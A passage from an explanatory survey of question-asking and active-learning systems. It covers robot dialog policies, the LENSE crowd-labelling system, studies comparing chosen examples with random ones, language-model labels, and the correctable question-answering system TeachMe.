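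This needs thousands of conversations, so they replaced the robot and its users with a simulation based on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs whose contents people have described and labelled. The system received a description of one of four images and could ask about eight others. A program answered its questions from the labels, so it answered "no" if the labels didn't mention a word, even when the word fitted the image.

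Before each action, the policy observes signs of whether a guess would succeed:

- how reliable the classifiers are for the words in the description
- how far the best image's score is above the others'
- whether the two most reliable classifiers agree on that image
- how long the conversation has lasted

It also observes signs of whether a question would be useful, such as how good the classifier for a word already is, how often earlier users needed the word, how often their conversations succeeded, and whether the question is off-topic. For a yes/no question about an image, it observes how close the image is to the classifier's dividing line and whether it resembles other images.

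The policy earns 200 points for a correct guess, loses 100 for a wrong one and loses 1 for each question. A correct guess therefore scores 300 points more than a wrong one, so asking a question raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a correct guess by more than a third of a percentage point. Padmakumar, Stone and Mooney chose these numbers because they gave the best results, and did not measure how much a question bothers people.

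After training, the system discarded all its classifiers and started again on new images, each associated with at least one word that hadn't appeared in training. The table gives results for the last 100 of 1,000 test conversations.

| System | Correct guesses | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 29% | 16.0 |
| Learned policy | 44% | 13.0 |
| Learned policy that cannot judge its guess | 37% | 6.1 |
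| Learned policy that cannot judge its questions | 35% | 6.2 |

The fixed rule used 16 turns and scored only four points above chance, while the learned policy did much better with fewer questions. The learned policy also spread its questions more evenly over words, so it had fewer very weak classifiers. The two restricted policies weren't significantly better than the fixed rule, but they asked less than half as many questions as the full policy. One of them might be preferable if users' time should count for more than it does in these rewards.

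Most of the learned policy's questions were off-topic, but it's not clear that it had learned their value. Each conversation was scored separately, and the classifiers were updated only after every 100 conversations. Under the setup described, an off-topic question took a point off the conversation where it was asked and helped only later ones. A policy that maximised this score would guess immediately. The learned policy may have kept asking because it was first trained on conversations run by the fixed rule, which asked many questions.

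### Clarifying and learning in the same conversation

The system in that experiment couldn't ask "Is the thing you want blue?" Padmakumar and Mooney (2021) added questions like this in *Dialog Policy Learning for Joint Clarification and Active Learning Queries*. Their system looks for a product that a shopper has described, using images from the shopping site Wish labelled with 228 attributes, such as "dress", "sleeveless" or a colour. It can ask whether an attribute applies to the product the shopper wants. To improve its classifier, it can also ask whether an attribute fits another image, or which of the other images it fits.

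The system estimates each image's probability by multiplying the classifier's probabilities for the attributes the shopper has mentioned or confirmed. For an attribute the shopper has rejected, it multiplies by one minus the probability. Suppose a shopper asks for a red dress, two images score 0.81 and 0.72, and the system asks whether the dress is sleeveless. If the classifier gives 0.9 for "sleeveless" on the first image and 0.2 on the second, a "yes" raises the first image's share from 53% to 84%. If the classifier has never learned "sleeveless" and gives 0.5 for both, the answer leaves the shares unchanged. A question that teaches the system an attribute can therefore make later clarifying questions useful.

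The system chooses the best clarification, the best question for improving its classifier (a teaching question), and whether to ask one of them or guess. It can learn how to make each choice or follow a fixed rule. The table shows its results with 1,000 candidate images per request and a limit of 20 turns.

| What the system learned to choose | Correct guesses | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed rules only) | 17% | 20.0 |
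| Which clarification; which teaching question | 27% | 20.0 |
| Whether to ask or guess; which clarification | 15% | 14.2 |
| Whether to ask or guess; which teaching question | 9% | 1.0 |
| All three | 33% | 9.4 |

The fully learned system got almost twice as many requests right as the fixed rules, in half the turns. But its success depended heavily on the choice of learning algorithms. Padmakumar and Mooney tried two algorithms for each of the three parts. The best of the eight combinations had a success rate of 33%, and the other seven had rates of 6% to 19%.

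They also compared the system's success with and without clarifications across five batches of conversations. Teaching questions did not significantly improve its first guesses. The benefit of clarifying became significant only in the last two batches, after the system had asked its teaching questions. This fits the "sleeveless" example, in which a clarification is useless until the system knows the attribute.

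The fixed rule for clarifications chose the attribute with the highest expected information gain and did poorly. Padmakumar and Mooney blame the classifier's probabilities, which were unreliable because most attributes were rare in the training images. A program that already knew the right product and picked the clarifications that most favoured it succeeded 80–85% of the time without any teaching questions. No real system can choose that way, but the result shows that the answers could have given the system far more information than it got.

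Padmakumar and Mooney then tested the system with people. In pilot tests, workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk mentioned fewer attributes than product descriptions contain, and both systems failed too often to compare. The researchers made the task easier by using 100 random images instead of 1,000, and retrained the system. In simulation, it then succeeded 65% of the time, against 23% for the fixed rules. With 50 workers per system, it succeeded 16% of the time (about eight conversations), against 6% (about three) for the fixed rules, a difference that could be due to chance.

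The likely cause is that people's use of words doesn't match the dataset's labels. Workers disagreed with the labels even about attributes that the researchers had expected to be simple, such as colours. This is a particular problem for off-topic questions. A person who answers a clarifying question about "navy" knows which product they want, so their own meaning of the word is what matters. But when the same person teaches the system "navy" for other shoppers, the system also learns their idiosyncrasies.

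### When a question for later is worth asking

An off-topic question has a cost now and a possible benefit later. Let c be the cost to the person who answers, n the number of later requests, p the share of them that use the word, g the average increase in the chance of getting such a request right, and v the value of getting it right instead of wrong. The question is worth asking if

n × p × g × v > c

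Suppose one answer raises the chance of success by one percentage point whenever the word comes up. With the 2018 rewards, where the gap between a right and a wrong guess is 300 times the penalty for a question, the question is worth asking if one in three such words comes up once in a later request. But if the penalty is a tenth of the value of a correct result, as in the room-booking example, the word has to come up in ten later requests.

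In Thomason and colleagues' study, people used 71 different words in round 1, of which 32 came up again in round 2 and 32 in round 3. Over 40 games, a word therefore returned in an average of 0.9 later rounds. That is enough to justify a question about a typical word if asking takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show that a more demanding question would be worthwhile. Common words such as colours return more often than the average, which is why the learned policies track how often people use each word. The objects were also similar across rounds, so fewer of the old words might be useful in a home or office where people keep bringing in new kinds of things.

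On-topic questions don't depend on such a forecast. The user can see why the robot is asking and may benefit at once. But a robot that sticks to the current request can learn only about the words in that request, which it may already know well. It may also lose its chance to ask about other words, because it can only point at objects that are in front of it. An off-topic question makes most sense when the robot is already confident about the current task and the user can spare a moment.

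In Padmakumar and Mooney's retrained system, the learned policy asked many teaching questions and few clarifications at first, then did the reverse as testing went on. The first users of a new system therefore do more of the teaching, and later users get more of the benefit. In a household, the same few people teach and benefit, so a household robot has more reason to ask teaching questions than a shop assistant serving strangers.

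### Questions that are easy to answer

Choosing questions only for what they teach the robot can make them harder to answer. A robot that uses uncertainty sampling may jump between subjects, and Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that this slows people down and leads to more mistakes. They designed a strategy that takes the flow of the questions into account to reduce the teacher's workload. They compared it with uncertainty sampling and a mixture of the two in a study where 26 people taught NAO, a small humanoid robot. The mixture was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how hard people felt they had to work.

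How often a robot may ask questions is a separate decision from what it asks about. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a robot called Simon under three rules. Simon asked a question on every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher requested one. Under the last rule, the person decides when to spend time teaching the robot, so questions that don't serve the person's own purpose are much less objectionable.

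*Active Learning within Constrained Environments* (2019) describes a robot learner that chooses questions by imitating an expert questioner and considering what its environment allows it to ask about. On two sets of tasks, the robot did significantly better than uncertainty sampling and strategies that focused on the task.

Explanations can also make an informative question easier to answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that has learned a task from a person but has learned some aspects of it badly. The robot asks the person which of several behaviours they prefer, instead of asking them to teach it again. It chooses comparisons that bear on the aspects it is unsure about and tells the person which aspects to pay attention to. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only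 a few. That result covers only the choice of questions, and the effect of the explanations has to be tested with people.

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for questions between on-topic and off-topic. It is for household robots that need to know whose mug is whose and where things belong. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. While they drink from a cup, the robot might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" The question is about something the user is holding, but they have not asked the robot for anything, and the answer is useful only for later requests.

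The system first lists facts that could change how it helps with an object in future, then removes those it already knows. A language model scores each remaining fact g for relevance to the current activity, R, and for usefulness to later help, U, both from 0 to 2. The system multiplies them:

V(g) = R(g) × U(g)

The system asks about the fact with the highest value, or waits if every value is zero. A very useful fact with no connection to the current activity scores 2 × 0 = 0, so the system does not ask about it then. Thomason and colleagues' inquisitive robot had no such limit and asked about "heavy" in the middle of a conversation about a blue cylinder.

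In a laboratory arranged like a home, 18 people each put away three sets of five objects. With one set, they chose what to teach the robot. With another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and with the third, it asked while they worked. Both times, the robot sought the same kinds of information and asked at most three questions per object.

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions. People found it easier to keep track of what the robot still had to learn when it asked questions. They had less trouble recalling the circumstances when it asked during the task than when it asked afterwards. Eleven of the 18 people ranked questions during the task as their first choice, but some said that these interrupted them, and some preferred to wait until the end. The comparison measured how people experienced teaching the robot, so it doesn't show which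 kind of questioning would make the robot more helpful later.

A clarification can also serve later requests if the robot remembers the answer. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, an agent that controls a robot and can ask the user to choose between objects that look alike. Thea stores settled answers as standing preferences so that it doesn't ask the same question twice. The user answers only questions that matter to their own request, and the robot learns from the answers. The difficulty is deciding whether an answer also applies to later requests. Someone who points to the blue cup when asked "Which cup?" may mean that it is always their cup, or only that it is the clean one today. If the robot mistakes a choice for today for a lasting preference, it will keep bringing the blue cup without asking again.

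## A text labeller that buys human labels only when unsure

*On-the-Job Learning with Bayesian Decision Theory* (Werling, Liang and colleagues, 2015) describes a text-labelling system that starts with no training data. Texts arrive one at a time, and each needs its labels quickly. When the system is unsure of a word, it pays crowd workers to label it immediately. It uses their answers both to finish the current text and to train its model, so it should need to buy fewer labels over time.

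The system, LENSE, is short for "Learning from Expensive Noisy Slow Experts". Its main task was named-entity recognition, which means finding the words that name people, places or organisations. The running example is the tweet "Soup on George str.". Relief workers might search such tweets after a disaster, and would want "Soup" marked as a resource and "George str." as a location. A model that has seen few examples may take "George" for a person.

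### Ask, wait or answer

For each text, LENSE repeatedly chooses one of three moves:

- **Ask.** It buys a label for one word. It can buy several before doing anything else, including several for the same word.
- **Wait.** It pauses until the next worker replies.
- **Answer.** It returns the most probable labels for the whole text, and the exchange ends.

The value of ending at a given moment is

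U = A − (n × m + t × d)

Here A is the expected accuracy of the labels, n the number of labels bought, m the price of each, t the time taken and d the penalty for each unit of delay. This is the value of information from the room-booking example, with an added penalty for delay. LENSE doesn't have the true labels, so it calculates A from its own model's probabilities.

To predict the result of buying a label, LENSE assumes that workers answer correctly 70% of the time, roughly the rate Werling and colleagues measured, and that their errors are spread evenly over the other labels. It also estimates how long a reply will take. Its model treats the labels of neighbouring words as related, so one reply can be enough to label two words. For example, after a worker labels "George" as a location, the model assigns a higher probability to "str." being part of the same location.

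Considering every possible sequence of questions, replies and delays would take far too long. LENSE samples them instead, by playing out imaginary versions of the exchange:

1. It starts from the present state, meaning the replies received, the questions still pending and the time elapsed.
2. At its own turns, it picks the move with the best average result so far, plus a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
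3. At the crowd's turns, it draws a reply and an arrival time at random from its assumptions about workers. Arrival times can take endless values, so it mostly reuses outcomes it has already drawn and adds new ones slowly.
4. When an imaginary exchange ends, it calculates U and credits the result to the moves that led there.

After many rounds, the real move with the best average result is likely to be the best choice. Programs that play board games use the same technique, called Monte Carlo tree search.

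### When one more label is worth its price

Suppose the model gives "George" a probability of 0.6 of being a location and 0.4 of being a person, and a correct label is worth 1. If LENSE answers now, it is right with probability 0.6. If it buys one label, there are three possibilities:

- The worker says "location" (a 46% chance), and the probability of a location rises to 0.91.
- The worker says "person" (34%), and the probability of a person rises to 0.82.
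- The worker picks one of the other two labels (20%), which fits neither reading, and the probabilities stay where they were.

On average, LENSE would then be right with probability 0.82, so the label is worth 0.22. If the label costs 0.05, including the delay, LENSE should buy it.

Whether LENSE should buy a second label depends on the first reply. If the first worker said "location", one more label is worth nothing, because even a reply of "person" would only return the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Two replies of "person" would change the answer, but they are so unlikely that buying both labels gains only 0.03. If the first worker said "person", a second label is worth 0.04, which is less than its price. LENSE should buy again only if the first reply fitted neither reading. It could ask two workers at once to save time, but four times in five the second label would be worth less than it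 cost.

With these error rates and two possible labels, a single reply can change the decision only if the less likely label has a probability above one in eight. Buying a label is therefore of little use when the model is already 90% sure of a word, so spending falls as the model learns.

### Names at half a cent a label

Werling and colleagues tested LENSE on 657 English news sentences. They paid workers half a cent per label, plus a dollar each for being on call. The last column of the table shows what a 20-word sentence would cost at half a cent per label.

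| Method | Labels bought per word | Delay per word | F1 | Cost of a 20-word sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker labels every word | 1.0 | 0.47 s | 80.2 | 10 cents |
| Majority of three workers | 3.0 | 0.75 s | 85.4 | 30 cents |
| Majority of five workers | 5.0 | 1.35 s | 87.3 | 50 cents |
| Online learning, no questions | none | none | 60.9 | none |
| Fixed confidence threshold | 0.61 | 0.41 s | 88.3 | 6.1 cents |
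| LENSE | 0.45 | 0.27 s | 88.8 | 4.5 cents |

The paper's headline gains of 8% and 28% are differences in F1 points. LENSE scored 8 points higher than a single crowd worker labelling every word without a model. It did better for less than half the money because its model labelled the easy words and it could ask people again about the hard ones.

LENSE's 28% lead is over online learning, a model that trained on the correct labels of every earlier sentence but could not ask anyone about the current one. This baseline had better training data than LENSE, which learned only from workers' fallible replies. But its score includes the first sentences, which it labelled with almost no training, and these count heavily in a set of only 657. The gap therefore shows the value of having people available from the start, and it would probably shrink on a much longer stream.

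Comparing LENSE with the fixed-threshold system shows the effect of LENSE's decision rule. The fixed-threshold system also bought labels for uncertain words, but it sent all its questions at the start and did not account for time. It was only half a point less accurate, so LENSE's planning mainly cut the number of labels by about a quarter and the delay by about a third.

The method is well suited to finding names because most words in a sentence aren't names, and the model soon learns to label those without asking. LENSE couldn't save labels this way when sorting film reviews into positive and negative. It got 98.6% right with 3.2 labels per review, while a majority of five workers got 98.7%. When its model could use only counts of individual words, LENSE never became confident enough to stop asking and bought 3.5 labels per review. On photographs of four celebrities, it bought 2.4 labels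 per picture and was as accurate as a majority of three workers, a saving of about a fifth.

Before the tests, Werling and colleagues collected five replies for each item from real workers. They replayed these with their original delays, so that worker quality was the same for every method. They also dropped the "miscellaneous" category of names, which non-experts find hard to apply.

### Do chosen labels beat random ones?

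LENSE buys labels to help it label the current text correctly. The experiment doesn't show whether those labels also train a better model than the same number bought for random words, which is the advantage claimed for active learning. Lewis and Gale's headline classifiers sometimes needed 500 times fewer labels when the model chose which headlines to label, and in 2021 Wang and colleagues still described the saving over random sampling as a plain benefit of active learning.

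By then there was a good deal of evidence against it. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested three models and three selection rules on four collections of short texts, such as film reviews and customer reviews. Each model began with a small random sample and then chose which texts people should label next. The researchers compared it with the same model trained on an equal number of randomly chosen texts. The model that chose its own texts did better in 60.9% of the comparisons, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

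At least one selection rule beat random choice in three quarters of the combinations of model, collection and sample size. But the best rule varied, and a practitioner has to choose one in advance. Testing the rules first would require labelling a large random sample, which active learning is meant to avoid. Early results are not a reliable guide either, because a rule's lead often disappeared later in the same run.

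Results were better for named-entity recognition, where chosen sentences consistently beat random ones, though usually by less than two points. On one news collection, a simple model scored 75.5 with sentences it had chosen and 73.8 with random ones.

In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) investigated why such studies contradict one another. In one earlier study they review, random choice beat most selection rules in 89% of the experiments. Another study repeated a large benchmark and found that more than half of the rules had no significant advantage over random choice, contrary to the original results. Gonsior and colleagues ran 4.6 million combinations of 92 datasets, 28 selection rules, three models, six batch sizes and 100 starting points. They conclude that two studies with different settings agree only by chance. Even different implementations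 of the same rule gave surprisingly different results.

People who use active learning are happier with it than these results suggest. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Thirty-three had run an active-learning project with human annotators since 2020, most often with uncertainty sampling. They rated 91% of the projects successful, but thought active learning itself had been effective in only 67%. Still, 28 of the 33 would use it again.

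We can't tell from the survey whether choosing the examples helped. Someone who labels 2,000 chosen texts doesn't find out how well 2,000 random ones would have worked, and a project can succeed because its labels are good, regardless of which texts were labelled. Romberg and colleagues also personally invited 601 people who had published on active learning, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented.

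Experiments from 2026 mostly favour choosing texts at random. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tried four selection rules with four classifiers, starting from 30 labelled comments and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. No rule reliably beat random choice, whether the labels came from people or a language model.

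Their results do show a small advantage for choosing by uncertainty, though. With human labels, choosing the comments with the highest entropy gave a better final score than random choice for all four classifiers, by 0.002 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. With labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it scored better for two classifiers, the same for one and worse for one. An advantage this small may not justify retraining a classifier after every batch.

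Choosing examples also did little to improve the tuning of language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues had models write several replies to each prompt, asked a judge which of two was better, and trained the model towards the preferred one. The active version picked the prompts on which the model's replies were most uncertain, then the pairs of replies that it rated furthest apart. The resulting model beat the original no more often than one trained on random pairs, and each active cycle took about 20 times as long.

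Active choice did protect one small model, Google's Gemma-2B. It lost almost nothing on general benchmarks when the pairs were actively chosen, but about 10 points in some settings when they were random, because a few training runs collapsed. Programs judged the pairs in these experiments, which made labels cheap, and no model had more than 7 billion parameters.

By contrast, *From Human Annotation to Automation*, a 2025 study of Arabic sentiment, found that active learning consistently beat training without it on three datasets and cut the number of labels needed. Gonsior and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect the same on other datasets.

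### Why the advantage disappears

A model chooses examples that are hard for it, but different ones may be hard for another model. When Lowell and colleagues trained one model on texts chosen by another, it did better than with random texts in only 37.5% of the comparisons. On film reviews, a neural network scored 67.2 after training on random texts, 67.0 on texts it had chosen and 65.1 on texts chosen by an older kind of classifier. The names were again an exception, and there the second model still did better than with random sentences. Teams often keep labelled data after replacing the model it was collected for, so a team that replaces its model every year may be left with a collection worse than a random one.

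Sometimes a model is unsure because it can't learn the answer. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight selection methods on systems that answer questions about pictures, and none beat random choice. The methods kept picking questions that require reading text in the picture or knowledge that isn't in it, such as "What is the symbol on the hood often associated with?" The models stayed uncertain about these however many they saw, so the labels were wasted. When the researchers removed such questions from the pool, the chosen examples became more useful, and the more they removed, the greater the improvement. The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong because the researchers tested the suspected cause by changing it.

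Selection can also add little when no category is rare. It helped Lewis and Gale partly because their categories were rare. Hakimi and colleagues had first used a language model to cut 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that discussed immigration. GPT-5.2 judged about a fifth of these hostile, so a random sample already contains plenty of hostile and non-hostile comments. They warn that their result may not hold for an unfiltered collection. Rarity may also explain the better results on names, which are scarce among ordinary words, but Lowell and colleagues did not test this.

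All these methods, LENSE included, rely on the model's confidence reflecting how likely it is to be right. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested this for a model called Jev on labels to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. On six of 14 tasks, at least 85% of those labels were right. On a task about empathy, 78% of Jev's labels had that much confidence, but only 38% of those were right, hardly better than its accuracy on the whole task. A system that asked people only about the other 22% of items would have missed most of the errors. On most tasks, though, items with higher confidence were still more likely to be right, so ranking items by confidence was useful even where the confidence values were inaccurate.

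In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked a language model's work on clinical trial documents. They reviewed the 40 items on which the model was least confident and upheld 35. They also reviewed 24 random items and upheld all of them. This suggests that errors are more common among low-confidence items, but the samples are small. A difference this large would arise about one time in twelve even if the model's confidence were unrelated to its errors.

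The most important change since LENSE is that a language model can supply the labels. Hakimi and colleagues compared the cost of these labels with the cost of labels from people. The table shows their results for two of the four classifiers. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for hostile and non-hostile comments.

| Training labels | Number | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
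| People, random comments | 530 | $44 | 0.677 | 0.695 |
| People, most uncertain comments | 530 | $44 | 0.703 | 0.714 |
| People, every comment in their sample | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.2, same comments | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.2, nearly the whole pool | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

Three of the four classifiers did best with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels, which cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels. The fourth, german-bert, did best with the human labels. At these prices, having people label 530 carefully selected comments is cheaper than having them label 3,800, but not cheaper than having GPT-5.2 label everything.

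GPT-5.2 also labelled comments better when the question was split into two steps. When asked in one step whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, it tended to answer yes whenever immigration and a negative tone appeared together. The two-step version asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The researchers had originally split the question for the crowd workers, who often disagreed with one another on the single-step version.

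Six crowd workers labelled the 1,200 comments used to score every classifier. Without their labels, nobody could have known that the cheap labels were good enough. The score hides errors that the language models share. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 found hostility more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points, and buying more labels from the same models can't correct that.

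Cheap labels can also mislead people who use them directly. Romberg and colleagues cite *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which tested whether researchers would reach the same statistical conclusions with a language model's labels as with human ones. The model's labels led to wrong conclusions in over a third of cases.

The usual compromise, according to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), is to have a language model label everything and have people review its low-confidence labels. This is LENSE's approach, except that the model doesn't start from scratch, and it has the same problem of false confidence. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human labels had a confidence above 0.9 in 2–14% of their errors. The share was 11–30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A moderator who checks only doubtful cases would therefore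 see a smaller share of the errors made by classifiers trained on the language models' labels.

### Asking about labels that are probably wrong

If a collection already has labels, cheap or otherwise, people's time may be better spent on correcting the bad ones than on adding new ones. In 2009, Nallapati, Surdeanu and Manning, in *CorrActive Learning*, proposed a method for finding them:

1. Train a classifier on all the labels, including the wrong ones.
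2. List the examples on which the classifier disagrees with the given label. Rank them by 1 − P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y for example x.
3. Show a person the top few, and change the labels that the person rejects.
4. Train again and repeat, until the classifier disagrees with no label that the person hasn't already checked.

If an example is labelled "positive" but the classifier gives it a 3% chance of being positive, it scores 0.97 and ranks near the top. Uncertainty sampling would not select it, because the classifier gives its own answer a 97% probability.

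A test of the method used 7,042 entries from American court records. Non-experts had marked whether each entry reported a judge's order on the meaning of a patent's claims. Such orders are easy to confuse with proposed orders and requests to reconsider an order. A legal expert saw about 160 entries, four at a time, and corrected about 100. If those were the only errors, 160 entries picked at random would have contained two or three on average.

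The classifier's F1 score rose steadily from about 85 as the expert worked. Part of that rise may come from the test, because the researchers scored the classifier on the collection that the expert was correcting, and the corrections mostly replaced labels that differed from the classifier's predictions. The researchers also point out that one person did the work in one sitting.

They then simulated the method on about 5,000 training labels, with 20% of them artificially made wrong. The method showed the simulated expert about 820 examples, and about 80% of these, roughly 650, were mislabelled. A random check of the same number of examples would find about 160 errors. The method still missed about a third of the errors.

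The classifier's accuracy improved by 9.7% at that error rate, but in the first few rounds random checking improved it more. Nallapati and colleagues suggest that the most obvious mistakes lie far from the boundary between the two categories, so correcting them does little to help the classifier locate that boundary. When more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, the method lost much of its advantage because the classifier began to learn the errors themselves.

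The simulated errors were random, which makes them easier to find than many real ones. If every annotator mistakes the same kind of proposal for an order, the classifier will learn the mistake and its predictions will match the wrong labels. The crowd workers who all named Kalipharma as the seller made this kind of error.

A language model can now search for faulty labels without having to learn from them. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two collections of English sentences paired with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers found that 42.5% of the translations in one and 42% in the other were wrong. The researchers then had language models judge each translation and propose replacements for the bad ones, and people reviewed the suspicious cases. With this guidance, people had to review fewer than 20% of the items to make 90% of the first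 collection correct, compared with more than 76% without it.

The model must have made more than a third of those corrections by itself. Only 57.5% of the translations were right at the start, so people correcting 20% of the items could have raised that to at most 77.5%. The saving therefore depends on which items the model shows people and on whether its own replacements are right. The model rarely rejected correct translations. Google's Gemma, one of the models tested, rejected only about 3% of them in the first collection.

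Showing people an existing label can influence their answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggested label. Language models appeared much more accurate when scored against these workers' labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. A reviewer who is supposed to catch a model's mistakes may therefore approve them. *Double Triangle Annotation* shows reviewers conflicting labels from two models instead of a single label, so they have to choose. If both models make the same error, no reviewer sees it.

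## A question-answering system whose beliefs its users correct

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes a question-answering system called TeachMe that shows the statements behind each answer, so a user can correct the one that led to a mistake. TeachMe stores the correction and uses it for later questions, whereas changing a wrong label fixes one example and doesn't show the reviewer what led the model to the mistake. TeachMe's language model never changes, unlike the database parser that Yao and colleagues retrained on users' answers.

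TeachMe answers a question in four steps:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "A magnet can attract a penny."
2. Its language model writes a short argument for each statement, made up of a few premises from which the statement should follow.
3. It asks the model whether each premise is true and discards any argument with a premise that the model rejects. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues say that the model "believes" a statement if it answers yes to this question.
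4. It scores the remaining arguments and gives the answer with the best one.

If the answer is wrong, either a premise is false or the conclusion doesn't follow, so the user knows where to look.

### A magnet and a penny

In the paper's main example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, on the grounds that magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe uses this fact but still answers yes, now on the grounds that a magnet can attract copper, a mistake its first argument had hidden. The user marks the new premise as false, and TeachMe changes its answer to no.

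TeachMe's memory now contains the facts that a penny is made of copper and that a magnet cannot attract copper. When the user asks about a copper pan, TeachMe finds the second fact and answers correctly the first time.

When TeachMe finds no argument that passes its own check, it lists the facts it considered and asks the user which one to use. One user asked where a paw print would be a fossil, with "hard stones" among the options. TeachMe had generated the two facts it needed, that a paw print in sedimentary rock is a fossil and that sedimentary rock is made of hard stones, but had labeled both false. The user marked the first as true and told TeachMe to use the second, and TeachMe then answered correctly.

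For each new question, TeachMe searches the memory by keyword, retrieves up to five sentences, and adds them to the model's input when it writes its arguments. TeachMe also makes the model write one argument that begins with each sentence, so each one appears in at least one argument. These arguments still have to pass the truth check, so a correction can affect the answer but doesn't determine it.

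### What the teaching achieved

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested TeachMe with a simulated user on two collections of multiple-choice questions, OBQA and QuaRTz. Each question came with the key fact behind its right answer. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the simulated user added that fact to its memory. TeachMe then answered new questions without further help.

| | OBQA | QuaRTz |
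|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 4,957 | 1,348 |
| Test questions | 500 | 557 |
| Correct, same model answering without arguments | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Correct, TeachMe before teaching | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| Correct, TeachMe after teaching | 77.0% | 75.9% |

The simulated user had to supply facts for only 25–30% of the training questions for TeachMe to score within about one point of a version whose memory held the key facts for all of them. But that upper limit was low. Having to give arguments had reduced TeachMe's accuracy somewhat, and after teaching it was only 1.8 points better on each collection than the same model answering directly.

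The test questions were new, but many depended on the same key facts as the training questions. The original QuaRTz used different facts in its training and test questions, so the researchers divided it again to make the facts overlap. The results therefore show that a correction helps with other questions about the same fact, such as the one about the copper pan.

On OBQA, corrections changed 74 answers from wrong to right, but the number of right answers rose by only 22, so corrections must also have changed about 52 from right to wrong. In a sample of 50 answers that had improved, about a quarter were right by luck, after the search had retrieved an irrelevant fact. Among 50 answers that stayed wrong, the search failed to find a necessary fact that was in the memory in 27 cases, and the fact was missing from the memory in only 12. More teaching would do little for those 27 without a better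 search.

Eight people from the researchers' institute then taught TeachMe. Each corrected its answers to five questions, one for each of five key facts, taking an average of 19 minutes and 13.5 corrective actions. On 26 other questions about the same facts, TeachMe's score rose from 38% to 55%. It had plenty of room to improve because the researchers had chosen topics on which it did badly.

About 61% of the users' actions supplied a fact of their own, which a yes/no question can't elicit. Only 12% marked one of TeachMe's statements as false. The users' facts sometimes caused errors too. One user had taught TeachMe that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. TeachMe retrieved this sentence for a question about gills and changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

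Recent systems use the same idea with much stronger models. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that stores corrections and the outcomes of its tasks in an external memory. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed collection of documents. The memory was also useful to other models. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections into rules for later tasks, reports that giving an agent its past feedback doesn't ensure that the agent follows it.

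### When the system asks first

TeachMe's teachers already knew the answers to their questions. Someone who asks because they don't know the answer may not notice when it's wrong, although they might notice a false premise, such as the claim that a penny is made of magnetic metal. A system that starts the correction itself doesn't depend on the user noticing the error.

In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) built a bot that answers a teacher's questions about films from a small store of facts. In some tests the bot couldn't interpret the question because of spelling mistakes, in others it couldn't identify the relevant fact, and in others the fact was missing from its store. The table compares a bot that never asked questions, in training or in the test, with one that always asked before answering. A simulated teacher answered the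 bot's questions.

| Problem | What the bot asks | Correct, never asks | Correct, always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled question | "What do you mean?" | 75.4% | 88.9% |
| Misspelled question | whether a corrected version is what the teacher meant | 74.2% | 80.7% |
| Relevant fact unclear | which fact is relevant | 88.3% | 98.5% |
| Relevant fact unclear | whether one particular fact is relevant | 88.8% | 98.7% |
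| Needed fact missing | what the answer is | 33.9% | 88.4% |

"What do you mean?" did better than the targeted question because the teacher always replied with the question spelled correctly. A real person might repeat the spelling mistake. The last row measures only whether the bot remembered an answer it had heard, which is narrower than what TeachMe's tests measured. The teacher told the bot the answer, talked about other things, and then asked the same question again.

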